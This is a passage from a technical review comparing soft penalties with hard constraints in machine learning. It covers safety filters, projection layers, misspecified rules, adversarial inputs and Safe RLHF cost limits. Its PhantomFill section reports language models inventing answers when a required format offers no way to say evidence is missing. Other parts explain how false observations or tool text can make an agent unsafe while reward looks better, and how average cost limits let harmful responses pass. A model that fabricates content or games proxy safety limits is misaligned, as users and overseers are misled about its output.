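Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 made the car slower and increased violations to 20.7%, so a stronger penalty isn't always safer. Alternating steps worked well with large weights too, but used more computation. Cao and Borrelli prove their guarantees only for states in the training data, under conditions that the racing task doesn't meet. They attribute the improvement to the data instead. The safety steps changed where the car drove during training, so the expert's examples came from safer situations.

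The expert itself broke the rules in 26% of runs. With a filter running, there were no violations in 120 runs, and laps took 5.219 seconds. Removing the filter saved about 0.08 seconds per lap but led to violations in 1% of runs. Cao and Borrelli still recommend a filter as a fallback.

### When a penalty helps

Networks with built-in constraints often train best with a soft penalty added. Without its penalty, DC3 produced large violations on fixed problems, and ENFORCE uses a penalty to supply the direction that its projection removes. In control, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combine a filter that prevents unsafe actions during training with a penalty that teaches the policy to stop proposing them. They found that penalizing the squared size of the filter's correction worked best.

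But the penalty doesn't always improve the return. In the building task, with the filter in the environment, every penalty weight Markgraf and colleagues tried lowered the return. At w = 1, the filter never intervened, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1 because the policy stayed away from the boundary and performed its task less well. In the obstacle task with A2C, the return fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −56.1 with the largest one. On the pendulum, the TD3 policy with the filter in the environment hardly ever triggered the filter even without a penalty, so there was little for a penalty to improve.

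Zhang and colleagues train their policy with the filter in place but leave the safety penalty out of its reward, to avoid a conflict between safety and the task. In the example of the object on a line, a policy trained this way through an exact barrier-function filter had a return of −219.40, almost equal to the best possible −219.37. The task rewards positions outside the safe region, so the best safe behaviour is to stay close to the boundary, and the policy doesn't need a signal to move further inside.

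Training through the filter still mattered. In a driving task from the Safety Gym benchmark, the return was 19.2 when the policy trained through the filter and 9.0 when it learned without regard to the filter's corrections. This fits the earlier finding that a network with a projection layer does better when it trains with the layer in place.

FAITH's own filter is a neural network, which Zhang and colleagues train with a penalty. It learns to change the proposed action as little as possible while keeping a second network's estimate of future harm below a limit. When no action meets the limit, an ordinary projection has no solution, but this filter favours the action with the least predicted harm. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk without entering protected areas, 99.95% of runs were safe, and the policy kept 97% of its unfiltered return.

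A learned filter takes the place of a hard constraint, but it is trained with a soft penalty, so its output is not guaranteed to be safe. Its behaviour also depends on the penalty weight. In the object-on-a-line task, reducing the maximum weight to a quarter of its original value lowered the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%.

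## Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

A built-in constraint guarantees only that an output meets the formal constraint. Even when the constraint works as designed, the system can still give a bad answer or compute the constraint from false information.

The filter on the robot near the wall limits its approach speed, in metres per second, to half the gap in metres. In an unfamiliar room, the policy might always propose a speed of 0, which is safe but useless. If the sensor reads 5 metres when the gap is 4, the filter allows up to 2.5 metres per second, although the limit should be 2. It reports no violation because 2.5 is within the limit for the measured gap.

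The damage depends on the kind of sensor error. If the sensor always reads 1 metre too much, the filter still allows 0.5 metres per second at the wall, so a robot that starts 4 metres away and drives at the permitted speed hits the wall after about 3.2 seconds. If the sensor instead reads 25% too much, the permitted speed still falls to zero at the wall, so the robot has to brake harder but doesn't crash.

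An engineer who knows that the sensor is never off by more than 1 metre can subtract 1 metre from every reading. The robot is then safe, but it can't come closer than 1 metre to the wall even when the sensor is right.

### Feasible outputs under a shift

*Constrained Machine Learning Through Hyperspherical Representation* (Signorelli and Lombardi, 2025) compares penalties and built-in constraints under a distribution shift. The network takes 128 numbers and outputs a vector of 768, which must lie inside a ball of radius 10. The input numbers range from −0.8 to 0.8 in training and from −1 to 1 in testing, so nearly every test input has some entries outside the training range.

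| Method | Feasible test outputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 34.1% | 0.071 |
| Lagrangian training | 91.2% | 0.068 |
| Projection added after training | 100% | 0.050 |
| Hyperspherical representation | 100% | 0.010 |

In the last method, which is the paper's own proposal, the network outputs a direction from a fixed feasible point and a fraction between 0 and 1. The final output lies that fraction of the way from the point to the boundary. In the budget example with non-negative spending, the direction of (0.9, 0.5) from (0, 0) meets the boundary at (0.64, 0.36), and a fraction of 0.5 gives (0.32, 0.18). The network cannot output a plan that overspends. Training compares directions and fractions with those of the correct answers, so no gradient has to pass through a projection. Converting the direction and fraction into the final output was also about 700 times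 faster than the projection.

The shift alone probably doesn't explain the 34.1%. Signorelli and Lombardi moved any target that lay outside the ball onto its surface, and in 768 dimensions almost all of the targets lay outside. A slight outward error therefore violates the constraint even on a familiar input, and they report no results on familiar inputs for comparison. The projection's lower error is expected, because the ball is convex and the targets satisfy the constraint.

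The second test used forecasts of 48 hourly values, with limits on each value and on the change from one hour to the next. Feasibility was 89.4% without enforcement, 98.0% with Lagrangian training and 100% with either built-in method. Lagrangian training had the largest relative error, 0.191, compared with 0.124 to 0.130 for the other three.

Layers that stop after a fixed number of steps are less certain to give feasible outputs on unfamiliar inputs. In the budget example, the first step of the Πnet solver leaves the excess unchanged, and each later step reduces it to a third. If an unfamiliar input makes the raw plan overspend by 40 instead of 0.4, ten such reductions leave an excess of about 0.0007 instead of 0.000007. Continuing until the remaining violation is small enough would solve this but make the running time unpredictable.

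### A limit that changes after training

The limit can also differ from the one used in training. A projection layer that takes the limit as an input can enforce a new one without retraining. For example, if the budget for two outputs combined is 0.8, the layer changes (0.9, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.2). Lagrangian training doesn't provide this ability, because its multipliers are used only during training.

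Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*, keep updating the multipliers at run time. Their model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce power settings for 200 users of a shared radio channel, each of whom needs a minimum average data rate. The users interfere with one another, so a good solution alternates between settings that favour different users. After each denoising step, the method uses the average violation to update the multipliers, as in Lagrangian training.

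The network receives the current multipliers as input and was trained on a range of them. If the required rate rises, violations grow, the multipliers rise, and the network shifts towards settings that serve the neglected users.

Hadou and colleagues trained the model for a minimum rate of 0.6 and tested it at other rates. Its violations grew more slowly than those of a model whose multipliers were frozen after training. The researchers expect this to work only while the multipliers stay close to the range seen in training.

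The constraints also hold only approximately, even at the familiar rate of 0.6. The method met 95.5% of the requirements at that rate, compared with 85.6% when the multipliers were fixed at zero, and the worst-served 1% of users received a rate of about 0.42 or less.

### Harder Sudoku puzzles

Logical puzzles such as Sudoku are a stricter test, because a single wrong digit makes the whole board invalid. In their position paper *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) use Sudoku to argue that neural networks need an exact checker or solver when rules are strict and easy to check. They accept that built-in layers are enough for continuous constraints such as linear inequalities, but their argument concerns discrete rules that link many choices.

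Most of their figures come from Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, who trained on 9 × 9 boards with 31 to 42 digits given and tested on boards with 17 to 34. The rules are the same, but fewer given digits generally make a puzzle harder. The share of boards solved correctly was:

| Solver | Familiar boards | Harder boards |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 98.3% | 3.2% |
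| Ordinary transformer | 98.6% | 5.2% |
| Recurrent relational network | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| IRED | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| AKOrN | 100% | 89.5% |

A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so every wrong board breaks a rule or changes a given digit. The share of boards with violations therefore rose from 1.7% to 96.8% for SATNet and from 0 to 10.5% for AKOrN. SATNet has a layer that solves a smoothed version of a logic problem, but it learned the rules from examples. Such a layer, like the one OptNet used on small Sudoku puzzles, enforces whatever rules it has learned, and rounding its answer to whole digits can introduce more errors.

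Kong, Zhang and Liu claim that extra computation can't eliminate these violations. They cite ConsFormer, a model that improves a board step by step, which Xu, Li and colleagues trained with soft penalties in *Self-Supervised Transformers as Iterative Solution Improvers for Constraint Satisfaction* (2025). With 10,000 steps instead of 2,000, ConsFormer solved about 12 percentage points more of the harder boards but still left many unsolved.

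A newer result weakens the claim. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) solved 98.5% of the same harder boards with a small network in which each cell exchanges information only with its neighbours. A single run solved 66.1%, and they reached 98.5% by running the network 2,048 times on each puzzle and keeping the board with the highest average confidence. Kong, Zhang and Liu would consider their position refuted by a violation rate below 1%. The 1.5% of boards left unsolved is above that threshold but far below the 10.5% they present as a plateau.

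Extra computation can help identify correct answers, contrary to their claim that it provides no way to tell them from incorrect ones. AKOrN computes a quantity called energy for each attempt, and Miyato and colleagues found that Sudoku boards with low energy tended to be correct. Choosing the lowest-energy board from 4,096 attempts raised accuracy from about 52% to 89.5%. Checking directly that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 would prove a board correct, which low energy does not.

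Enforcing the rules can also recover answers whose digits the network ranked highly but did not all choose. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), a network solved 531 of 1,000 puzzles, and all 469 failures were complete boards that broke the rules. A search limited to valid boards and the network's four most likely digits for each blank solved 754. The experimenters chose four digits per blank using the same puzzles, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

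Kong, Zhang and Liu recommend checking every answer from the network and passing failures to an exact solver. The output then always obeys the rules, however bad the network is. For Sudoku, though, the network is unnecessary because, by their figures, an exact solver takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest puzzles, while a network takes about 10 milliseconds. The arrangement makes more sense where exact solving is slow. They cite a routing problem with 100 stops and time windows, in which ten rounds of correction reduced the share of infeasible routes from 38.22% to 0.03%.

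### A correct solution to the wrong puzzle

The position paper credits one system, NeurASP, with zero violations, but only "given perceived inputs". *NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) uses a neural network only to read the digits from a picture of the board, and an exact logic solver then fills in the blanks. If the network reads a 1 as a 7, the solver may return a valid solution to a different puzzle from the one in the picture.

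The rules can expose some reading errors. Two 7s in a row can't both be right, and neither can a set of digits that allows no solution. NeurASP uses this to choose the most probable reading that is consistent with the rules:

| Training pictures | Network alone reads the board correctly | With the basic rules | With the requirement that a solution exists | Puzzle solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
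| 15 | 15% | 49% | 71% | 71% |
| 19 | 72% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are identical because the solver itself never makes a mistake. With 15 training pictures, 29% of the puzzles still ended with a wrong solution. The 100% with 25 pictures comes from test boards made by the same puzzle generator, so it doesn't show that the network could read another typeface. The wall sensor has no such check, since a gap of 5 metres is as plausible as one of 4.

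Errors in reading images also affect systems without an exact solver. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023) reports that SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles given as symbols but 63.2% of those given as images. When Etcheverry and colleagues gave their network images, it solved 87.8% of easy boards like those in training but 18.9% of hard ones.

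*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a layer that guarantees its outputs obey the rules but can still return wrong answers. It sets variables one at a time, giving each the most likely value that still allows a valid completion, so an early mistake is permanent and later choices have to fit around it. Only 66% of its Sudoku boards were correct, though the strongest competing method that could handle problems of this size got only 25% right.

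### Inputs chosen to cause harm

An attacker can look for the input errors that do the most damage. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies policies trained to maximize reward under a limit on expected cost, usually with Lagrangian methods. The attacker can make small, bounded changes to the policy's observations but can't change the real state.

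They find that even an optimal policy is vulnerable to observation errors. In most problems of interest, breaking the limit would earn more reward, so the best safe policy uses all of the permitted cost and leaves no margin. Any policy that earns more must exceed the limit. An observation error that raises an optimal policy's reward therefore makes it unsafe, and an operator who watches only the reward would see an improvement.

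Liu and colleagues also bound the damage. If the attacker changes the observation in one state only, the expected cost rises by at most

2Lε · (p · C + γC / (1 − γ))

Here ε is the size of the observation error, and L measures how sharply the policy's behaviour changes with its observations. C is the largest cost of a single step, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. A smoother policy that stays far from unsafe states is therefore harder to attack. But with γ = 0.99, the second term in the brackets is 99C, so the bound is informative only if L · ε is very small. Training on attacked observations made the policies safer in the experiments.

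A filter doesn't solve this problem if it reads the same false observation as the policy, because it then computes the wrong limit, as in the wall example. A filter with its own reliable sensor could still stop the robot. For a language-model agent, the false observation can be false text from a web page or tool.

Few studies seem to have attacked penalty-trained and filtered policies under the same conditions. The closest is *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), which ran the same attack on an original policy and on a version with a learned shield. The attack found fewer unsafe states with the shield. However, the shield gives no provable guarantee, because the system can't recover from some states and the detector that triggers the shield was trained only on attacks already found. The original policy didn't account for safety, so the experiment doesn't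 show whether a shield is better than a penalty.

### Inputs that leave a layer without an answer

Some inputs can stop an optimization layer from working. *Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) studies layers with equality constraints Ay = b in which an earlier part of the network computes A from the input. For some inputs, A becomes singular, which typically means that one of its rows is a combination of the others. The solver may then divide by zero and return NaN ("not a number"). If the layer was supposed to output a speed for a car's controller, the controller would receive no usable value.

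This can't happen if A is fixed and its rows are independent, as in the budget example, because no input can change A. HardNet's formula lets A depend on the input but requires its rows to be independent, so its guarantee also fails if an unfamiliar input makes them dependent.

The defence relies on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. A singular matrix has at least one singular value of zero. The condition number κ is the largest singular value, σ_max, divided by the smallest, and solvers become unreliable when κ is very large. Wong and colleagues choose a limit B and raise every singular value below σ_max/B to that level. The layer then solves A′y = b with the repaired matrix A′, whose condition number is at most B. The printed algorithm takes a minimum where this repair requires a maximum.

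They prove two bounds, where y′ is the layer's answer and y* is a solution of the original equations:

‖A′ − A‖ ≤ σ_max / B
‖y* − y′‖ / ‖y′‖ ≤ κ(A) / B

For example, if the constraints are y₁ = 1 and 0.001 · y₂ = 0.001, the right answer is (1, 1). The singular values are 1 and 0.001, so κ is 1,000. With B = 100, the defence raises the smaller singular value to 0.01, and the layer returns (1, 0.1). The relative error is about 0.9, well within the bound of 10, but the second output is a tenth of what it should be.

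The defended layer always returns a number, but that number may violate the original constraint. If A is singular, κ is infinite and the second bound places no limit on the error. Wong and colleagues suggest passing the error estimate to the rest of the system, where it can be used to determine whether the answer is reliable enough to use.

They tested the defence on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles with irregular regions, where the network had to infer the constraints from a picture, and on a car that sets its speed after seeing a traffic sign. Their most effective attack could change only the images, but it made the undefended layer fail every time in both tasks. With the defence, no attack succeeded at any of the four values of B they tried, from 2 to 200.

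The defence also improved performance when there was no attack. The share of correct Sudoku cells rose from 91% to between 93% and 96%. In speed planning, the average test loss fell from 7,929 to 6.6 with B = 2 and to 1,382 with B = 200. The undefended loss had a standard deviation of 38,565 over 30 training runs, so a few runs with very high losses probably account for most of the difference. Wong and colleagues suspect that the defence makes the layer's gradients more stable.

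A NaN is easy to detect, and the robot near the wall could stop when one appears. Wong and colleagues point out that driving has no single safe default, since a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash. Other failures are harder to notice. Some standard routines return a very wrong number for a singular matrix instead of a NaN. When Wong and colleagues gave contradictory inequalities to qpth, the solver library written for OptNet, it returned an ordinary-looking answer with no warning, while CVXPY reported that the problem had no solution.

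## When the constraint itself is wrong

A misspecified constraint is a formal rule that differs from what its author wanted. The error also produces no warning, because a check against the same rule finds no violations.

A rule can be wrong because it is too tight and forbids good outputs, or too loose and allows bad ones. Two rules can contradict each other, so that no output meets both. A system that learns a rule from examples may get it slightly wrong. A rule can also limit a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the rule's author cares about.

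### Rules that are too tight

If someone sets the limit at 0.8 instead of 1 in the budget example, projection turns the raw plan (0.9, 0.5) into (0.6, 0.2), although (0.7, 0.3) would have fit the true budget. More data can't correct this, because a network with this layer can't output a plan that spends more than 0.8, even if every training example spends exactly 1.

A squared penalty with the same wrong limit and c = 1 gives (0.7, 0.3), which happens to be the best plan under the true budget. This is luck. The raw plan exceeds the wrong limit by 0.6, and the penalty leaves a violation of 0.6/(1 + 2c). At c = 1 that is 0.2, exactly the size of the mistake in the limit. Total spending in other cases is:

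| Method | Limit wrongly set at 0.8 | Correct limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, c = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Squared penalty, c = 1 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Squared penalty, c = 10 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Projection | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A soft penalty can hide a mistake in a constraint, but it also permits violations, such as overspending, when the constraint is correct. *OptArgus* (2026), a system that looks for mistakes in optimization models written by language models, counts turning a hard constraint into a penalty as a mistake in itself. Its example is a chemical tank whose contents must never fall below a safety level. If the model only penalizes each shortfall, the optimal plan may let the level drop too low.

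Penalties make more sense when a rule has exceptions. *Encoding Implicit Relation Requirements for Relation Extraction* (2018), which concerns extracting facts from text, uses the rule that an actor is not a politician, but Arnold Schwarzenegger is both. A hard version of the rule discards one of the two facts about him, usually the one with lower confidence, while a soft version can keep both if the evidence outweighs the penalty.

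A required text format can also be too restrictive. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 language models social-media posts with the number of replies but not their text, and asked how people had reacted. In free text, GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of trials. When the prompt required a JSON form with a field for the overall sentiment and no way to report missing evidence, it made one up in all 40 trials. When the form allowed "insufficient evidence" as a value, it never made one up.

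The prompt only asked for the form, so a model could still refuse to fill it in. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in all 40 trials and explained why in ordinary prose, which a mask would have made impossible. Usman also tested five open models under a mask, and they invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials. Allowing "insufficient evidence" as an answer didn't help, because none of them used it in the fields that mattered. However, the same five models had already invented reactions in 82% to 100% of free-text trials, so the rate had little room to rise under the mask.

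### Rules that are too loose, learned or aimed at a proxy

If the limit is wrongly set at 1.2 instead of 1, projection returns (0.8, 0.4), which overspends by 0.2. A squared penalty with c = 1 overspends more, with a total of 1.27, because its solution also exceeds the incorrect limit.

To build a mask, software has to convert a JSON schema, which describes the permitted structure of a file, into a form that the decoder can check, and the converted rules can be looser than the originals. *DConstrain* (2026) reports 124 schemas for which the converted version accepted text that the original forbids. One schema requires an object (a set of named fields), but its converted version accepts the number 0. The paper searched specifically for such failures, so the count doesn't show how common they are.

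Language models can make similar mistakes when they write formal rules. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of what a program should do, along with a program that might be faulty, and asked them to write a formal specification that a verifier could check the program against. Some faulty programs passed because the models either wrote a specification too weak to expose the fault or copied the faulty behaviour into the specification. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem.

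A learned rule can be too loose in one place and too tight in another. Suppose a learner sees that a plan spending 0.7 is acceptable and one spending 1.3 is not. Any limit from 0.7 up to just below 1.3 fits both examples, and a layer would enforce whichever limit the learner picked. The filter in FAITH depends on a learned estimate of future harm, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate. Learned safety classifiers for language models have the same weakness.

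A proxy constraint may set the right limit on the wrong quantity. Suppose the fund wants to limit total cost, and the second item also needs upkeep worth half its price. The plan (0.7, 0.3) meets the budget rule but costs 1.15 with upkeep. A squared penalty with c = 1 gives about (0.77, 0.37), which costs 1.32. Neither method accounts for upkeep because neither formula includes it. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be the better choice when a proxy has no clear threshold, since a constraint would then set a sharper cutoff than the problem justifies.

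### An experiment with noisy constraints

In *Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints*, Lee, Mehta and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when some constraints contradict the correct answers. Their network labels the phrases that tell who did what to whom in a sentence. The constraints require each labelled phrase to match a phrase in the sentence's parse tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure. This usually helps, but the parse tree and the correct labels sometimes disagree.

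They compared two ways of applying the constraints. The first, A* search, looks for the highest-scoring set of labels under the constraints. The second is their own gradient-based method, which adjusts a temporary copy of the network's weights for each sentence. If the output breaks a constraint, a gradient step makes that output less likely, while another term keeps the weights close to their original values. The method stops when the output meets the constraints or it reaches its step limit.

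The table gives F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct (precision) with the share of correct phrases that the network finds (recall):

| Method | Noise-free constraints | Noisy constraints |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 84.40 | 84.40 |
| A* search | 84.51 | 77.48 |
| Gradient-based method | 85.63 | 84.87 |

With noisy constraints, A* search scored almost 7 points below the network without constraints, while the gradient-based method scored slightly above it. The improvement came from precision, because the gradient-based method tended to predict no phrase instead of a wrong one. Its recall fell by half a point, and the share of sentences with every label correct fell from 69.4% to 68.5%, so even this method was slightly worse than no constraints for a user who needs whole sentences to be right.

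The experiment compares strict with flexible enforcement, but it does not test a method that guarantees the constraints are met. Even with noise-free constraints, A* search fully repaired only 40% of the sentences that had violated them, and the gradient-based method repaired 42%.

### How far a wrong rule can shift the outputs

Patel and Damiano prove how much a wrong rule changes the results of exact constrained decoding, which draws each permitted output in proportion to its probability under the unconstrained model. Let S be the set of outputs that the specified rule allows, T the set that the true rule allows, and P the probability under the unconstrained model. The distance between the two constrained distributions is

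1 − P(S ∩ T) / max(P(S), P(T))

This distance, called total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The formula holds because the distributions overlap only on outputs that both rules allow. The distance is at most the probability of the outputs on which S and T disagree, divided by the probability of the larger set. The same limit applies to the error at any single position in a sequence.

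Suppose that 60% of a model's plans spend at most 0.8, 30% spend between 0.8 and 1, and 10% spend between 1 and 1.2. With the limit wrongly set at 0.8, P(S) = 0.6 and P(T) = 0.9, so the distance is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or one third. Plans that spend between 0.8 and 1 should make up a third of the outputs, but the decoder never produces them. With the limit wrongly set at 1.2, the distance is 0.1, because a tenth of the outputs overspend.

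The harm therefore depends on the model as well as the rule. If 89% of the plans spent at most 0.8 and 1% spent between 0.8 and 1, a limit of 0.8 would shift the distribution by only about 0.01.

The result holds only for exact sampling and only when both sets have positive probability. Ordinary masking adds further distortion. A decoder that returns the most likely output can also give a completely different answer if the wrong rule forbids that output, even when the output's probability is small.

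Patel and Damiano also tested wrong rules on 150 artificial sequences of activities, using a decoder that returns the most likely permitted sequence. With the correct rules, the decoder labelled 98.1% of positions correctly. Leaving out the rules about order made almost no difference, and 99.3% of the outputs still obeyed them, evidently because the model rarely broke them. When the rules put two activities in the wrong order, every output obeyed the supplied rules but violated the true ones. The decoder still labelled 92.8% of positions correctly, so accuracy alone might not have exposed the mistake.

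### When no output meets the rules

If each of two items must receive at least 0.6 from a budget of 1, a projection layer has no point to project onto. Patel and Damiano gave their decoder rules that required each of two activities to come before the other, and it returned nothing in all 150 attempts. In Lagrangian training, the multipliers keep growing when a constraint can't be met, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend using this growth to detect the problem. Training with a fixed penalty settles on a compromise and gives no such sign.

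*Elastic ODYN* (Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the quadratic programs in robot controllers often become infeasible because of modelling errors, disturbances or conflicting tasks. *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method* (2024) warns that infeasibility also arises easily when a network learns the constraint matrices. In *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025), a network chooses the whole-number variables first, and its choice may leave no solution for the rest.

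All three use slack variables, which let the solver exceed a limit at a cost. In *Elastic ODYN*, the problem becomes, for inequalities:

minimize f(y) + (1/(2γ)) · ‖s‖²
subject to g(y) ≤ s

A solution now always exists. For any y, the smallest allowed slack is s = max(0, g(y)), so the layer minimizes f plus a squared penalty on the violation, with weight 1/γ. The layer applies this penalty every time the network runs, not only during training.

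As γ approaches zero in the example with conflicting rules, the plan approaches (0.533, 0.533), which misses both minimums by 0.067 and exceeds the budget by the same amount. The solver in *Elastic ODYN* also lets the engineer choose in advance which constraints stay hard. If the budget is hard and only the minimums have slack, the plan never exceeds the budget and approaches (0.5, 0.5).

Squared slack allows small violations even when the rules don't conflict. With only the correct budget rule and γ = 0.01, the plan spends 1.002. A linear penalty on the slack avoids this if its weight exceeds the multiplier, but it brings back the kink, and Papatheodorou and colleagues prefer the squared version because it is smooth. *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method* removes the kink by adding variables, which takes more computation. An engineer could also try solving the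 problem with hard constraints first and add slack only if the solver finds no solution.

Another remedy is to repair the constraints. Papatheodorou and colleagues first solve the problem with slack, then move each relaxed limit by the amount of its violation and solve the result as a hard problem. In the example, the minimums become 0.533 and the budget becomes 1.067. This takes only a few more iterations and gives meaningful multipliers. It solves a slightly different problem from the one the engineer wrote, as does the repair of singular matrices that Wong and colleagues use.

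The third remedy is a fallback action. Zhang and colleagues simulated a humanoid robot being pushed near an area it must not enter. With their learned filter, the robot stayed out of the area in 85% of runs, compared with 22% without a filter. After a hard push, it fell away from the area instead of trying to keep its balance. In the runs where every method failed, the filtered robot entered the area about 40% less deeply on average than the unfiltered one.

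For text, the equivalent is an output format that allows the model to decline. When Usman asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fill in a form about a customer call that nobody had transcribed, the model returned a JSON object of its own design that reported insufficient data. If the required format allowed such an object, other software could recognize it and pass the case to a person.

These remedies keep a system running, but they can hide the contradiction from the people who could resolve it. Recording the size of the slack on each run would expose the contradiction.

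### Checking and correcting a rule

Ramirez and colleagues argue that explicit constraints make a system more accountable. People can check, report and contest a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes it has to change it visibly. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes a requirement, but it can look like ordinary tuning. In the budget example, an accountant could compare 0.8 with the approved budget and find the mistake, but a penalty weight of 1 doesn't correspond to any particular budget.

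This argument is strongest against a weighted sum that leaves out the limit. A classical penalty includes the limit, as in max(0, y₁ + y₂ − 0.8), so the accountant could find the mistake there too. But the accountant couldn't tell from the limit alone how much the network will spend, because that also depends on the penalty's weight.

A projection layer is also easier to correct, because it can enforce a new limit without retraining the network. The network may still need retraining if it has learned to produce plans that spend less than 0.8, because the layer leaves those plans unchanged.

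More complicated rules are much harder to check than a single number. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether formal rules about a robot team's movements would guarantee that it won a game of capture the flag. On average, their answers were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules did guarantee a win, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50%. People were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed the team to lose, which are the most important ones to catch in an audit. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Experience with formal methods helped somewhat, but translating the rules into English made no significant difference.

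Explicit constraints are easier to audit only when people can understand them. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that if users misunderstand a property they have written, nothing stops the software from applying it.

People may find it easier to judge examples than formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system that asks users to label sample behaviours as acceptable or not, and to give hints in ordinary language. It never asks them to approve a formula, because non-experts can't be expected to know whether it matches what they want. The choice of samples matters because only some distinguish between possible constraints. A plan that spends 1.1 would separate a spending limit of 1 from a limit of 1.2, but a plan that spends 0.5 would not, because both limits allow it.

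## Language models trained or steered under safety constraints

A mask can make a language model's output follow a grammar, but nobody can write exact rules for what makes an answer harmless. Developers therefore train a second network on human judgements to recognize harm, and use its scores as the constraint. Most apply that constraint only during training, through a penalty or a multiplier.

### Separating help from harm

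Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model on human judgements. People compare two responses to the same prompt x, and a network known as a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score r. It assumes that

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the sigmoid function, so a lead of one point means a probability of 73%. The language model π then learns to maximize

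E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model π_ref. Without it, maximizing the score tends to make the text worse.

A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. They therefore asked people to rank responses separately on each quality and to label each response as safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmfulness rankings and the safety labels. C gives positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones.

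Dai and colleagues wanted C ≤ 0 for every response, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximize E[R(x, y)]
subject to J = E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. They solve the problem with Lagrangian training, and update the logarithm of the multiplier so that λ stays positive:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J

With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, a violation of J = 2 raises λ to 1.22. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for multimodal models.

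The 2023 experiment started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that responded harmfully to 53.08% of the test prompts. After three rounds of training, human labellers put the figure at 2.45%. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training data. Dai and colleagues compared one round of their method with the weighted sum R − νC at seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. None of the seven balanced the two aims as well, but they were widely spaced, and a weight between them might have done better.

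### What a limit on the average allows

Suppose that 1% of a model's responses have a cost of 50 and the other 99% have a cost of −1. The average is 0.5 − 0.99 = −0.49, so the model meets a limit of 0. If it answers a million prompts, about 10,000 of its responses are very harmful. Lagrangian training would not correct this, because the multiplier falls when J is negative.

The model can also produce more harmful responses and still meet the constraint by lowering the cost of its harmless ones further. If the harmless responses in the example have a cost of −2 instead of −1, the share of responses with a cost of 50 can rise from 2.0% to 3.8% before the average reaches 0.

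The cost model also makes mistakes. The version that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds agreed with the human safety labels on about 86% of test responses. Even a limit on every response would therefore constrain only the cost model's score, which is a proxy for harm.

### Testing the model before release

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the finished model meets even the average limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. Afterwards it scores the model's responses to those m prompts and calculates an upper bound on the expected cost:

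average + t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t distribution. For a 10% risk of error and a large m, t is about 1.28. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Training uses a similar but deliberately pessimistic bound as its constraint, to make the model more likely to pass.

The probability that HC-RLHF returns a model whose expected cost is over the limit is then at most the chosen risk, here 10%. But this guarantee applies only to the average cost. In the example where 1% of responses are very harmful, s is about 5.1. With 4,000 test prompts, the bound would be around −0.39, and the model would almost certainly pass.

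The t-test also assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when high costs are rare and the sample is small. If 2% of responses cost 50 and the rest −1, the true average is 0.02, just over the limit. With 50 test prompts, there is a 36% chance that none of the sampled responses is harmful, in which case the model passes. Chittepu and colleagues mention an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which only requires the costs to have a known range.

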